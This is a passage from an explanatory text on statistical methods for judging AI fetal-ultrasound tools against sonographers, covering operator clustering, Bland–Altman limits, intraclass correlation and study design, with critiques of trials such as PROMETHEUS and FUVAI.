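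Counting images instead of scans understates the uncertainty, because several images of one fetus can be poor for the same reason. A PROMETHEUS operator contributed about 35 images, and 35 agreements out of 35 would give a lower limit of 90%. But those images show only two or three fetuses, and if one of them lay face down throughout the scan, several of its images would be poor.

### Clustering and the design effect

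*Recommendations for the analysis of individually randomised controlled trials with clustering* suggests that patients of the same health professional may have similar outcomes because of that professional's skill, training or enthusiasm. Scans by the same operator may also be similar because of how the operator uses the zoom and calipers. Statisticians call this similarity clustering and measure it with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which here is the share of the total variation in verdicts that lies between operators.

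The *design effect* converts the ICC into a loss of information. If each operator supplies m images:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

Each image shares its operator's tendencies with the m − 1 other images from that operator, so the design effect grows with m. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent images that would estimate the average equally precisely.

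If 29 operators contribute 35 images each, about the size of one arm of PROMETHEUS, and the ICC is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 34 × 0.05, or 2.7. The 1,015 images then give about as much precision as 376 independent images. If agreement is 90%, accounting for this clustering increases the margin of error from 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points.

| ICC | Design effect | What 1,015 images are worth |
|---|---|---|
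| 0 | 1.0 | 1,015 |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 757 |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 376 |
| 0.10 | 4.4 | 231 |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | 130 |
| 1 | 35.0 | 29 |

Even an ICC of 0.05 allows for real differences between operators. If average agreement is 90%, it means that the operators' true agreement rates have a standard deviation of nearly 7 percentage points. With an ICC of 1, an operator's first image predicts all the rest, so 29 operators supply only 29 independent observations.

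The 0.05 is only an assumption, but Cook, Bruckner and colleagues (2012) calculated ICCs from ten surgical trials in *Clustering in surgical trials*. The median ICC between surgeons was 0.07 for complications, about 0.05 for patients' scores after knee operations, and 0.39 for operating time. Most individual estimates were very imprecise. For wound infections, the ICC was 0.07, with an interval from 0 to 0.18. Over that range, the 1,015 images could be equivalent to between 141 and 1,015 independent images.

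Clustering matters much less for a single plane, because each PROMETHEUS operator contributes only two or three images. With an ICC of 0.05, the 67 pairs provide about as much information as 63 independent pairs. That difference could change a borderline result, such as the p-value of 0.03 for the abdomen, but it can't explain a drop from 79% to 42% for the sagittal spine. The time saving also looks secure. The AI shortened scans by 9.3 minutes on average, with an interval of 7.4 to 11.1 minutes. If scan times cluster by sonographer as strongly as operating times do by surgeon, the interval would be roughly 6.9 to 11.7 minutes.

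Unequal workloads increase the design effect further. Cook and colleagues replace m with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. If half the operators supply 10 images each and half supply 60, the average is 35, but the adjusted figure is 53 and the design effect rises from 2.7 to 3.6. The surgical trials typically averaged 6 patients per surgeon, but the adjusted figure was typically 35 because a few surgeons did many of the operations.

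### Spreading the same images over more operators

If a study can afford a fixed number of images, the formula favours spreading them over as many operators as possible. The next table divides 1,015 images in three ways, again with an ICC of 0.05:

| Operators | Images each | Effective sample size | Exact lower limit for an operator with perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 203 | 91 | 98% |
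| 29 | 35 | 376 | 90% |
| 145 | 7 | 781 | 59% |

(The last column treats one operator's images as independent, so its figures are optimistic.) The first arrangement suits a study of whether these five people scan well. The last arrangement is much better for predicting how the AI will work for sonographers in general, but it can't be used to identify which sonographers the AI works badly for.

Collecting more images from each operator does not make up for having too few operators, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of operators divided by the ICC. With four operators, as in the first-trimester study by Cao and colleagues, the limit is 80 independent images if the ICC is 0.05.

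A study can also remove much of the difference between operators by having each one use both methods. *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Software to Aid in the Identification*, a 2025 study of fetal heart screening, did this with readers by having 14 doctors judge the same 200 examinations with and without AI. A strict reader is strict in both conditions, so the strictness largely cancels out when the two are compared.

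Cook and colleagues give the design effect for such a comparison as 1 − ICC for continuous outcomes. With an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 0.95, compared with 2.7 when each operator uses only one method for 35 images. In PROMETHEUS, each woman had both scans, which cancelled out differences between women but not between sonographers.

Its much larger successor, FRAIYA, does the reverse. The trial began recruiting in April 2026 and aims for 9,566 women, according to the ISRCTN registry. An app on the ultrasound machine's tablet assigns each woman to a scan with or without AI, so the same sonographer will presumably do both kinds.

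### Analysing clustered images

The simplest remedy is to calculate one figure per operator, such as the percentage of images on which the AI and the assessor agree, and to analyse those figures instead of the individual images. With 29 operators, an ordinary t-interval for the mean of the 29 figures accounts for the clustering. This works well when operators supply similar numbers of images, but it becomes awkward when those numbers differ or when the analysis must also account for differences between planes and between women.

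A *mixed-effects* or multilevel model can handle all of these together. For a yes-or-no verdict, it describes the probability p that an image is acceptable through its log-odds:

log[p / (1 − p)] = overall level + effect of AI + operator's deviation + woman's deviation.

The model assumes that the operators' deviations follow a bell curve around zero, and estimates the curve's width. Suppose a typical operator's images are acceptable 90% of the time, and the deviations have a standard deviation of 0.7. An operator one standard deviation below the typical operator then produces acceptable images 82% of the time, and an operator one standard deviation above does so 95% of the time.

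In a trial like PROMETHEUS, the analysis has to treat the sonographers' deviations as draws from a common distribution. No sonographer used both methods, so if each had a separate, unrestricted term in the model, the analysis could not separate the effect of the AI from differences between sonographers.

*Audit of transvaginal sonography of normal postmenopausal ovaries by sonographers* used a model of this kind to analyze experts' verdicts on saved ultrasound images. The model's predicted probabilities differed only slightly from the raw percentages, but it was useful because it could analyze all the data together and divide the variation among its sources.

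The variation due to operators is often hard to estimate precisely. *Repeatability and reproducibility of quantitative ultrasound cervical measurements in women at risk* estimated the sources of variation in how quickly sound fades in the cervix. The standard deviation was 0.14 between women and 0.03 between sonographers, but the interval for sonographers ran from 0 to 0.11, so the differences between sonographers could have been zero or almost as large as those between women.

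*Generalised estimating equations* (GEEs) do not use the bell curve. They first fit the average relationship, then calculate the standard error from how far each operator's images, taken together, depart from the fitted values. *Managing clustering effects and learning effects in the design and analysis* (Conroy, Blazeby and colleagues, 2022) explains that the results also differ slightly in meaning, since a multilevel model describes the effect for a particular operator, while GEEs describe the average over the population. In the example above, the typical operator reaches 90%, but the average over all operators is about 88%, because weak operators fall further below 90% than strong ones can rise above it.

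GEEs are unreliable with few operators because the standard error depends on how much operators vary, which is hard to estimate from a handful of them. In the simplest case, where each operator contributes the same number of scans and no correction is applied, a nominal 95% interval for the average contains the true value only about 85% of the time with five operators and about 94% with 29. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 40 clusters, which here means operators. Below that, researchers should use one of the published small-sample corrections, which widen the interval.

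Resampling is the most flexible approach, because it works for kappa, negative agreement or any other statistic. The important point is to resample operators and not images:

1. Draw 29 operators at random from the 29 in the study, allowing repeats.
2. Include all the images of each operator drawn, twice if the operator came up twice.
3. Calculate the statistic.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

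For PROMETHEUS, the unit to resample would be the study day, because the two sonographers on each day scanned the same women. Resampling also needs a reasonable number of operators. Drawing from five operators with replacement can produce only 126 different samples, and none of them includes an operator who scans worse than the worst of the five.

Published guidance gives limited help in choosing among these methods. Conroy and colleagues reviewed 28 documents on the design and analysis of randomised trials, and only five covered methods for analysing clustering. Ignoring clustering is the worst choice, because in trials that randomise whole groups it typically makes standard errors and p-values too small, according to *Appropriate statistical methods for analysing partially nested randomised controlled trials*.

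### Shrinking individual scores towards the average

A mixed-effects model also produces an estimate for each operator, and these estimates are less extreme than the raw scores. The adjustment is called shrinkage. A simple version is

adjusted score = group average + B × (own score − group average),

where B = m × ICC / [1 + (m − 1) × ICC].

The weight B is close to 0 when an operator has few scans and approaches 1 as the scans accumulate. With an ICC of 0.05 it is 0.14 for 3 scans, 0.34 for 10 and 0.84 for 100. If the group average is 90%, the adjusted scores are:

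| Scans | Adjusted score for an operator at 100% | Adjusted score for an operator at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | Not possible with 3 scans |
| 10 | 93% | 83% |
| 30 | 96% | 78% |
| 100 | 98% | 73% |

In the example of the 20 equally good operators, seven scored 100% by luck and would average 90% on their next 10 scans. The ICC is 0 in that example, so B is 0 and shrinkage correctly gives everyone 90%. When operators differ in skill, part of the gap between each operator's score and the average is real, and B estimates how much.

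Shrunken scores are closer to the truth on average, but they can hide a poor operator. Someone whose true agreement is 60%, and who scores 6 out of 10, gets an adjusted score of 80%. That is a sensible estimate given so few scans, but it doesn't show that the operator is competent, so the right response is to collect more scans from them. Shrinkage also assumes that everyone belongs to one group. A study that mixes trainees with specialists should pull each operator's score towards the average for their own level, or the trainees will look too good.

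### Ten people and five hearts

Swor, Yeo and colleagues (2022) used a different study design from PROMETHEUS in *Fetal intelligent navigation echocardiography (FINE) has superior performance compared to manual navigation*. Ten clinicians with little experience of obstetric ultrasound worked on recorded 3D volumes of the moving fetal heart. With FINE, the user marks seven structures and the software generates nine standard views, whereas manual navigation requires the user to turn and shift the planes until each view appears. All ten clinicians used both methods on the same five volumes, and an expert judged every view without knowing who had produced it.

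| View | Acceptable with FINE | Acceptable by manual navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Four chambers | 50 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Left outflow tract | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Three vessels and windpipe | 46 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Aortic arch | 48 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Abdomen | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The users obtained all nine views in 86% of attempts with FINE and 14% by hand. They took about 2 minutes with FINE, compared with 16 by hand.

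Swor and colleagues compared the success rates with Fisher's exact test, which treats the 50 results for each method as independent. For the four-chamber view, it gives p = 0.027. But the published totals don't show whether the six failures by hand came from six people or from only two. A sign test, which compares each person's two totals and counts how many people did better with each method, would give p = 0.03 if six people had failures and p = 0.5 if two did. For the timings, Swor and colleagues did use a mixed model that allowed for differences between users.

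The larger differences do not depend on one or two users. FINE produced a full set of views in 36 more attempts than manual navigation did. Each of the ten users made only five attempts per method, so at least eight of them must have done better with FINE.

Having only five hearts limits the study more than having only ten users. The recordings all showed normal hearts, with adequate image quality, little movement and the spine in a favourable position. If the aortic arch was hard to find in one recording, all ten users faced the same difficulty. Recruiting 100 users would reduce the uncertainty about users, but the study would still include only five hearts, so the analysis needs a term for the heart as well as one for the user. The users also received finished recordings, so the study tested their ability to find views but not their ability to scan.

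PROMETHEUS is stronger in both respects, with 58 people scanning 78 women. But in FINE, each person tried both methods on the same material, so its comparison of the methods is cleaner.

### Learning during the study

All ten FINE users tried the software first and manual navigation 7 to 19 days later. Swor and colleagues chose this order so that anything the users learned about the heart from FINE would help them with the manual method. Learning should have narrowed the gap between the methods, which makes the large difference more convincing. Tiredness could have widened it, since five volumes took about 80 minutes by hand and 11 minutes with FINE. Having half the users start with each method would have let the researchers estimate the effect of order.

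In PROMETHEUS, the AI-assisted scans were each sonographer's first, second or third with the tool, while the sonographers scanning by hand had a median of six years' experience. The trial compared beginners with the AI tool to experienced manual scanners. Suppose the share of acceptable images rises from 60% on a sonographer's first AI scan to 85% on the twentieth. A trial with only three scans per sonographer would produce a figure near 60%, and adding more sonographers would make that figure more precise without showing the later improvement.

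Performance can also decline with familiarity. Day and colleagues point out that sonographers who knew they were doing only a few research scans may have been more careful than usual. After several months, they might accept the AI's suggested image without looking at the alternatives.

To see either trend, researchers need a long series from each operator. Conroy and colleagues mention one simple tool, the *cusum* plot, which shows a running total of successes and failures. For a target success rate of 90%, each failure adds 0.9 and each success subtracts 0.1, so the line stays level while the operator meets the target and climbs when failures are too frequent.

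Suppose an operator has 4 failures in the first 10 scans, 1 in the next 10 and 1 in the last 10. The line climbs to 3.0 by the end of the first block and is at 3.0 again at the end of each later block. This is what one would expect from an operator who started poorly and then reached the target, although the overall success rate of 80% makes the operator look mediocre. With only 10 scans per block, luck could produce a similar pattern, so it is more convincing if several operators show it.

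When each operator has only a short series of scans, a multilevel model that includes each scan's place in the sequence can estimate the group's average learning curve. Three scans per person are enough to detect a steep early improvement across 29 people, but not to find where the curve levels off. FRAIYA plans to recruit for a year, so its researchers should be able to compare sonographers' first weeks of using the AI with their later weeks.

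## Agreement on measurements and quality scores

Agreement on measurements in millimetres depends on how large the differences are and whether they mostly go in one direction, since counting exact matches is not useful. Subtracting 5 mm corrects a system that always reads 5 mm too high, but if the system reads 5 mm too high on some heads and 5 mm too low on others, the measurements themselves have to improve.

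### Correlated at 0.99, but 5 mm apart

Suppose an AI system and a sonographer measure head circumference in ten fetuses at about 18 to 22 weeks (the numbers are invented, in millimetres):

| Fetus | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonographer | 152 | 158 | 163 | 167 | 171 | 175 | 180 | 184 | 189 | 196 |
| AI | 155 | 165 | 168 | 169 | 177 | 183 | 184 | 189 | 196 | 199 |
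| Difference | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

The correlation between the AI's and the sonographers' measurements is 0.99, but the AI's measurement is larger every time, by an average of 5 mm, which is about three days' growth at this stage.

Random differences can also be large when the correlation is high. *An end-to-end pipeline for automated fetal brain segmentation and biometry* compared automated and manual head circumferences from 84 fetal MRI datasets and found a correlation of 0.982, but the automated figure could be anywhere from about 14 mm smaller to 21 mm larger than the manual one. *Heart Morphometry in Standard Second Trimester Scan* used correlation to assess its repeat measurements but acknowledges that correlation does not measure absolute agreement.

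### The Bland–Altman method

The usual alternative, named after the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman, works directly with the differences:

1. Subtract the sonographer's measurement from the AI's for each fetus.
2. Average the differences to get the *bias*, here 5.0 mm.
3. Calculate the standard deviation (SD) of the differences, here 2.0 mm.
4. Calculate the *limits of agreement*, bias ± 1.96 × SD, here 1.1 to 8.9 mm. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should fall in this range.
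5. Plot each difference against the average of the two measurements and look for patterns.

The bias and the limits are estimates, so each needs a confidence interval. With n fetuses, approximate 95% intervals are

bias ± t × SD / √n

each limit ± t × SD × √(3/n),

where t is 2.26 for ten fetuses and close to 1.96 in large samples. The interval for the bias runs from 3.6 to 6.4 mm, and the interval for the upper limit from 6.4 to 11.4 mm. With 100 fetuses and the same SD, the study would pin down each limit to within about 0.7 mm.

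A slope in the plot means the bias changes with the size of the fetus. A funnel shape means the differences become more scattered as fetuses grow, as they also do between two sonographers. A single pair of limits in millimetres would then be too wide for small fetuses and too narrow for large ones. Expressing each difference as a percentage of the measurement usually solves this.

Some studies measure each fetus several times with each method. If the researchers average the repeats before comparing the methods, the limits will be too narrow for a clinic that measures once. They can add the missing variation back:

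variance for single measurements = variance of the differences between averages + (1 − 1/m) × (s₁² + s₂²),

where m is the number of repeats, and s₁ and s₂ are the SDs of repeated measurements of the same fetus by each method. Suppose each method measures three times, the averages differ with an SD of 2.0 mm, and the repeats have SDs of 2.5 mm for the sonographer and 1.0 mm for the AI. The SD for single measurements is then 3.0 mm, and the limits widen from ±3.9 to ±5.8 mm around the bias. The confidence intervals also need to allow for clustering by fetus.

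### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) also measures clustering among operators, but here it is the share of the variation in measurements that comes from real differences between fetuses. It has several forms, and they treat a constant bias differently:

| Form | What counts as error | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way, consistency | Random differences only | 0.99 |
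| Two-way, absolute agreement | Random differences and bias | 0.93 |
| One-way | Everything except differences between fetuses | 0.93 |
| Two-way, absolute agreement, average of both raters | As for absolute agreement, but for the average of two measurements | 0.97 |

The consistency form of the ICC is unaffected by the 5 mm bias, so absolute agreement is the better choice if the AI and the sonographer are to be interchangeable. The one-way form suits studies in which different people measure each fetus. An ICC for an average applies to a clinic that always averages two measurements, and would overstate reliability for one that measures once. Readers can't tell which form a paper used if it reports only "ICC = 0.97".

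Every form also depends on the mix of fetuses. For absolute agreement, the formula is

ICC = variance between fetuses / (variance between fetuses + variance from bias + random error variance).

In the next table, the AI and the sonographer differ exactly as before, with the same bias and the same limits of agreement. Only the spread of head sizes changes:

| Sample | SD of head circumference | ICC, absolute agreement |
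|---|---|---|
| All at 20 weeks | 7 mm | 0.77 |
| 18 to 22 weeks | 14 mm | 0.93 |
| 19 to 38 weeks | 53 mm | 0.995 |

A study can therefore raise its ICC from "good" to nearly perfect by also recruiting women who are later in pregnancy, even if the measurements are no better. The limits of agreement would not change, and they are in millimetres, so a clinician can compare them with the difference that would alter a patient's care.

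### Repeatability and reproducibility

*Repeatability* is how closely a method agrees with itself when the same operator uses it again under the same conditions. *Reproducibility* is how closely results agree when something important changes, such as the operator, the machine or the method. Papers use both words loosely, so it helps to check exactly what the researchers repeated:

| What is repeated | What can change the result |
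|---|---|
| The AI analyses the same video file | Nothing, if the software is deterministic |
| Someone replaces the calipers on the same frame | Caliper placement |
| The same operator scans again | Also the fetus's position and the choice of frame |
| Another operator scans | Also the operator's technique |
| Another hospital scans | Also the machine and its settings |

A deterministic model gives the same result every time it analyses the same file, but this is not evidence that the result is correct. A program that reported 175 mm for every fetus would be just as consistent. If a model draws one head 2.5 cm too large, it will make the same error whenever it analyses that video.

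Repeating the scan is a more useful test. In the first-trimester study by Eisenkolb and colleagues, the same operator recorded two sweeps, and the AI estimated gestational age from each. The limits of agreement between the AI's two estimates were wider than those between two different sonographers, although one would normally expect a change of operator to widen them.

### FUVAI and five sonographers

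Płotka, Klasa and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning Fetal Ultrasound Video Model Match Human Observers in Biometric Measurements*, tested a system called FUVAI on 50 videos from women between 19 and 38 weeks pregnant. The system chose its own frames and measured the head, abdomen and femur. Five doctors measured the same videos twice, at least two weeks apart. The paper calls them experienced sonographers, although two had less than five years' experience since their residency.

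| Measurement | Average difference between FUVAI and a sonographer | Average difference between a sonographer's two readings | Interobserver ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head circumference | 10.4 mm | 1.7–2.9 mm | 0.974 |
| Abdominal circumference | 10.6 mm | 2.3–2.9 mm | 0.963 |
| Femur length | 2.0 mm | 0.3–0.7 mm | 0.983 |

The ICCs look excellent because the fetuses ranged widely in size. Their head circumferences had an SD of about 53 mm, and with that much variation, an ICC of 0.974 means two raters typically differ by about 10 mm.

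That calculation also partly supports the paper's conclusion that FUVAI matches human observers. The ICC covers FUVAI and the five sonographers together, so it suggests that the sonographers differed from each other nearly as much as from FUVAI. Average differences between pairs of sonographers would have shown this directly.

The paper's "intraobserver" ICC of 0.972 for head circumference seems too low, because sonographers whose two readings differ by only 2 or 3 mm should have an ICC above 0.99 in this sample. The methods section describes one ICC for all six raters at each reading, so the figure may instead measure agreement between raters at the second reading.

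Płotka and colleagues also compared the six raters' average measurements with an analysis of variance (ANOVA) and found no significant difference (p = 0.985 for head circumference). But this version of the test doesn't account for all six raters measuring the same fetuses, so the large differences between fetuses hide differences between raters. If all five sonographers had agreed perfectly and FUVAI had measured every head 20 mm too large, p would still have been about 0.3. An analysis of the paired differences would have detected that error easily.

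Choosing which frame to measure may be a large part of the difficulty. On separate test images taken from shorter clips, FUVAI's average error was only 2.9 mm for the head and 3.8 mm for the abdomen.

### Measuring every usable frame

Instead of looking for one good frame, the system in *Whole examination AI estimation of fetal biometrics from 20-week ultrasound scans* measures every frame that shows the right structure and combines the results. It gives little weight to measurements that are far from the rest. The researchers compared it with sonographers' measurements in 1,457 recorded scans. They also ran the AI on the individual frames that the sonographers had measured:

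| Measurement | Bias, whole scan | Typical difference, same frame | Typical difference, whole scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head circumference | −0.30 mm | 4.34 mm | 3.23 mm |
| Head width | +0.90 mm | 1.28 mm | 1.86 mm |
| Abdominal circumference | −0.49 mm | 5.03 mm | 5.55 mm |
| Femur length | −0.51 mm | 1.53 mm | 1.63 mm |
| Width of the cerebellum | +0.27 mm | 2.1 mm | 0.91 mm |

The typical difference appears to be the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large differences. For head circumference, the whole-scan figures imply limits of agreement of about −6.6 to 6.0 mm. The paper concludes that using the whole scan improves agreement with sonographers, but agreement improved for only two of the five measurements. The whole-scan test was harder, though, because the researchers had removed the frames on which the sonographers placed their calipers.

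The researchers also tested the system on 20 women whom two sonographers had scanned on the same day. The differences between the AI's two head circumference measurements had an SD of 1.23%, compared with a published human figure of 2.75%. Only 15 pairs of scans had enough usable frames, but the 95% interval for the AI's SD, roughly 0.9% to 1.9%, is still below the human figure. For the femur, half of the pairs were unusable. Leaving out scans with poor views probably made the AI look more consistent.

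The system's starting assumption can also make it look consistent. Each estimate begins at the average size for the fetus's gestational age and moves away from it as measurements accumulate. The starting point should hardly matter with hundreds of frames, but with only a few, both estimates stay near that average and so agree with each other even if the fetus is unusually small.

### Measurements in PROMETHEUS

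In the PROMETHEUS trial, sonographers scanning by hand took each measurement three times and chose the best, while the AI combined tens or hundreds of measurements per scan. According to the preprint by Day and colleagues, the AI's measurements were more repeatable than the manual ones.

The repeatability test was harder for the AI than for the sonographers. The AI's two results for each woman came from separate scans by different people, because the researchers later ran it on the video of the manual scan. The sonographers' repeatability figure came from one person measuring three times during one scan. However, each AI result was an average over many frames, which removes much of the random error in a single measurement.

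The AI's bias relative to the manual measurements ranged from −0.26 mm for abdominal circumference to +4.94 mm for head circumference. Day and colleagues point out that nobody knows which method was more accurate, and that software could subtract the difference.

However, a correction needs testing on new patients. In the earlier whole-examination study, which used the same method, the head circumference bias was −0.30 mm, so subtracting 4.94 mm would have made those results worse. The trial used a newer ultrasound machine and scanned women at about 25 weeks instead of 20, and either change could have contributed to the difference in bias.

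It is better to test a correction on patients who were not used to fit it, as Qin, Khan and colleagues (2026) did in *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement*. Their model, SonoBase, outlines structures in many kinds of ultrasound image. It overestimated the heart's ejection fraction, the share of blood pumped out with each beat, by 5.5 percentage points. They repeatedly fitted a correction on half of the patients and tested it on the other half, where it reduced the average error from 6.6 to 5.0 points.

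### Borrowing a human benchmark

After subtracting the bias, Day and colleagues found less random error between the AI and a sonographer than between two sonographers. Only one sonographer measured each fetus by hand in the trial, so they took the figure for two sonographers from a 2012 study by Sarris and colleagues, as the whole-examination study also did. In the 2012 study, pairs drawn from three experienced sonographers measured 140 fetuses at 14 to 41 weeks. The 95% limits of agreement between two sonographers were ±4.9% for head circumference, ±8.8% for abdominal circumference and ±11.1% for femur length.

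Human disagreement stayed constant as a percentage of fetal size, so the wide range of gestational ages is not a serious problem. A bigger concern is that the sonographers in the two studies may differ in precision. Limits of ±4.9% correspond to an SD of 2.5% for the difference between two people, or about 1.8% for each person's own error. If the sonographers in a new trial were more careful, with errors of 1.2%, an AI with errors of 2.1% would differ from them with an SD of 2.4%, just under the 2.5% between two people. The AI would appear to beat the human benchmark even though its errors were 75% larger than the sonographers' in that trial.

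Human precision varies with training. *Standardization of fetal ultrasound biometry measurements* found that differences between sonographers and a lead sonographer shrank significantly over three rounds of practice and feedback, even though agreement was already high at the start.

The human and AI figures must also describe the same task. On head images, Qin and colleagues report an average error of 1.8 mm for SonoBase, compared with 3 to 5 mm between human observers. But SonoBase measured the same still images as the experts, with a box already marking the head. For two sonographers placing calipers on the same frame, the whole-examination study quotes a typical difference of 2.7 mm, which corresponds to an average of about 2.2 mm. SonoBase's average error is still lower than that, but only by about 0.4 mm.

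Płotka and colleagues also took their figures for human measurement differences from Sarris, and apparently confused the units. They give the differences as 0.99, 1.35 and 1.43 cm for the head, abdomen and femur, but those numbers are Z-scores, which express a difference relative to the normal variation among fetuses of the same age. A difference of 1.43 cm would be more than a quarter of the average femur length in their study.

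Converted properly, the Sarris limits imply average human differences of about 5, 9 and 2 mm for fetuses of this size, compared with FUVAI's 10.4, 10.6 and 2.0 mm. By this standard, FUVAI's head circumference measurements differed from the sonographers' by about twice as much as the sonographers' should have differed from each other. But the ICC suggests that the five sonographers in the study also differed by nearly 10 mm. Whether FUVAI "matches" humans on this measurement therefore depends on whether the benchmark is the Sarris limits or the differences among the study's own sonographers.

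A borrowed figure is useful for planning a study or for a rough check, but a claim that an AI is more precise than sonographers requires at least two sonographers to measure the same fetuses as the AI, under the same conditions.

### Quality scores

Ratings from 1 (reject) to 4 (optimal) are *ordinal*, meaning that higher ratings are better but the steps between them may not be equal. Weighted kappa suits such ratings. If its weights grow with the square of the distance between ratings, it gives nearly the same value as an absolute-agreement ICC, so reporting both adds little. A table of how often each pair of ratings occurred is more informative because it shows whether the disagreements are between "good" and "optimal" or between "reject" and "acceptable".

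Other scores add up points for separate criteria. In PROMETHEUS, experts gave an image one point for each criterion it met, then divided the total by the number of criteria for that plane. When a total has many possible values, researchers can analyse it like a measurement, using a Bland–Altman plot and an ICC. However, a difference of 0.2 does not mean the same thing on every plane, because the number of criteria varies. One disagreement changed an expert's score by 0.33 on the coronal spine, which had three criteria, and by 0.14 on the abdomen, which had seven.

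Equal totals can also hide disagreement. If one expert takes off points for visible kidneys and low magnification in an abdominal image, and another takes off points for a missing stomach and a missing vein, both give it five out of seven but disagree on four criteria. Studies should report agreement on each criterion as well as on the total.

When most images get full marks, the ICC has the same problem as kappa. Suppose two experts each score 100 images out of seven. Each gives 95 images a seven and five images a six, but they give the sixes to different images. Their scores never differ by more than one point, yet the ICC is about −0.05. If a score decides whether a sonographer must take another picture, the study should also compare which images each rater passes.

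Average quality scores also need to include the images that experts judged unacceptable. Day and colleagues averaged scores only for images that the experts judged clinically acceptable. For the coronal spine, the averages were almost identical, at 0.639 for manual images and 0.638 for AI images. But 55% of the manual images were acceptable, compared with 15% of the AI images, so the AI average is based on only about ten images. If unacceptable images counted as zero, the averages would be 0.35 for manual images and 0.10 for AI images.

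## Planning and reporting an agreement study

Researchers have to plan the blinding and the sample before the first scan, and the right choices depend on the study's question. They can recalculate a badly chosen average after the study ends, but they cannot blind assessors who have already seen the AI's answers or get a firm result from a sample with only eight unacceptable images.

### Matching the design to the question

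| Question | Design | Main statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI name planes as experts do? | Two or more assessors name each image blind; the sample includes neighbouring planes | Agreement for each plane, with the full table of which planes were confused |
| Does the AI accept and reject the same images as experts? | Blind verdicts on images that the AI did not select | Positive and negative agreement, with the four cells |
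| Could the AI replace one expert? | At least three assessors judge the same images as the AI | AI–expert agreement compared with expert–expert agreement, against a margin set in advance |
| Do operators differ? | Many scans from each operator, on similar patients | Mixed-effects model, with an interval for each operator |
| Do the AI's measurements match a sonographer's? | Two sonographers and the AI measure the same fetuses, with repeat scans | Bias and limits of agreement in millimetres |

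One dataset can serve several of these questions, but rarely equally well.

### The rarer category sets the sample size

To estimate a proportion p to within d, with 95% confidence, a study needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

independent images. For an agreement rate of 90% and a margin of error of 5 percentage points, that is 139 images.

A study of 139 images would measure overall agreement fairly well. But if 6% of the images were unacceptable, that would be only about eight images. If the AI rejected seven of the eight, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement on unacceptable images would run from 53% to 98%.

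The study needs 139 images that experts call unacceptable to estimate the agreement rate on such images to within 5 points, and so about 2,300 images in all. With the other 2,180 or so, the study could estimate a 90% agreement rate on acceptable images to within 1.3 points, which is more precise than necessary.

| Share of images that are unacceptable | Total images needed for 139 unacceptable ones |
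|---|---|
| 2% | 6,950 |
| 6% | 2,317 |
| 20% | 695 |
| 50% | 278 |

The share of images saved by hand that are unacceptable varies a lot between planes, so a pilot is worth running to check it. In PROMETHEUS, the share for sonographers ranged from 7% to 45% across the reported planes.

Deliberately adding bad images takes less work than collecting thousands of good ones, but the added images have to resemble the bad images that clinics produce. If they are obviously bad, the AI's agreement with experts on rejections will look too high. This enrichment also changes overall agreement and kappa, so those figures would no longer apply to an ordinary clinic.

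### A worked protocol

Suppose an AI system checks each image that a sonographer saves at the 20-week scan and prompts for another if it classifies the image as unacceptable. It also saves frames of its own. A hospital wants to know whether the AI's checks are nearly as good as another sonographer's.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Operators | 40 sonographers at four hospitals that supplied no training images |
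| Scans | 15 consecutive routine scans per operator, 600 in all |
| Main sample | The six required images from each scan, 3,600 in all |
| Extra frames | From each scan, one frame that the AI saved and one that it recognised as a required plane but did not save, 1,200 in all |
| Assessors | Eight, none of whom labelled training images; four judge each image blind |
| Repeat readings | 150 images per assessor, at least four weeks later |
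| Primary measure | The share of panel-rejected images that the AI also rejects, minus the share that a comparison reader rejects |
| Margin | The AI may be at most 10 percentage points worse |

The sonographers do not see the AI's output during the scans. Because they choose the main images themselves, the sample includes images that the AI would have rejected and planes that it failed to recognise. Researchers draw the extra frames at random to test the AI's own choices. They record how many frames they drew from, so a frame that represents 200 unsaved ones can count 200 times in an estimate of what the AI missed.

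Four of the eight assessors read each image. Before they do, a computer assigns three of them to a panel, whose majority vote becomes the standard, and makes the fourth the comparison reader. The AI and the comparison reader are both compared with the panel's vote, and neither contributes to it. All eight assessors take turns as the comparison reader, so the result does not depend on one person's strictness. At 24 seconds per reading, each assessor would need about 16 hours to read their share of the 4,800 images.

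The comparison reader also gives the AI a realistic target. If 6% of images are truly unacceptable and each assessor is right on 90% of images, with independent errors, the comparison reader would reject only 65% of the images the panel rejected, and so would an equally accurate AI.

Each assessor rereads 75 images that they accepted the first time and 75 that they rejected, because a random sample of 150 would contain few rejections. If assessors repeat 90% of their verdicts, 75 images are enough to estimate each assessor's repeat rate in each group to within about 7 percentage points.

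The margin needs a clinical justification. In 100 scans, the panel would reject about 36 of the 600 images, so a 10-point margin means the AI could miss up to four more inadequate images than a colleague would. The hospital might accept that because the AI checks the images while the woman is still in the room and the sonographer can take another, whereas a colleague who audits them weeks later can only call her back. For heart views, where a missed defect may need treatment soon after birth, a smaller margin would be easier to defend.

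An AI that rejected everything would meet this condition, so the protocol adds another. On images that the panel accepted, the AI's acceptance rate may be at most 5 percentage points below the comparison reader's. That allows about 28 extra needless repeats per 100 scans.

The main sample should contain about 216 images that the panel rejects, with a disproportionate number coming from weaker operators. With a weighted average of 10 rejected images per operator and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, so the 216 are equivalent to about 149 independent images. This is slightly more than the 139 needed, which leaves a little room for lost data. Clustering reduces the effective sample size more for the accepted images, where 3,384 are equivalent to only about 650 independent images.

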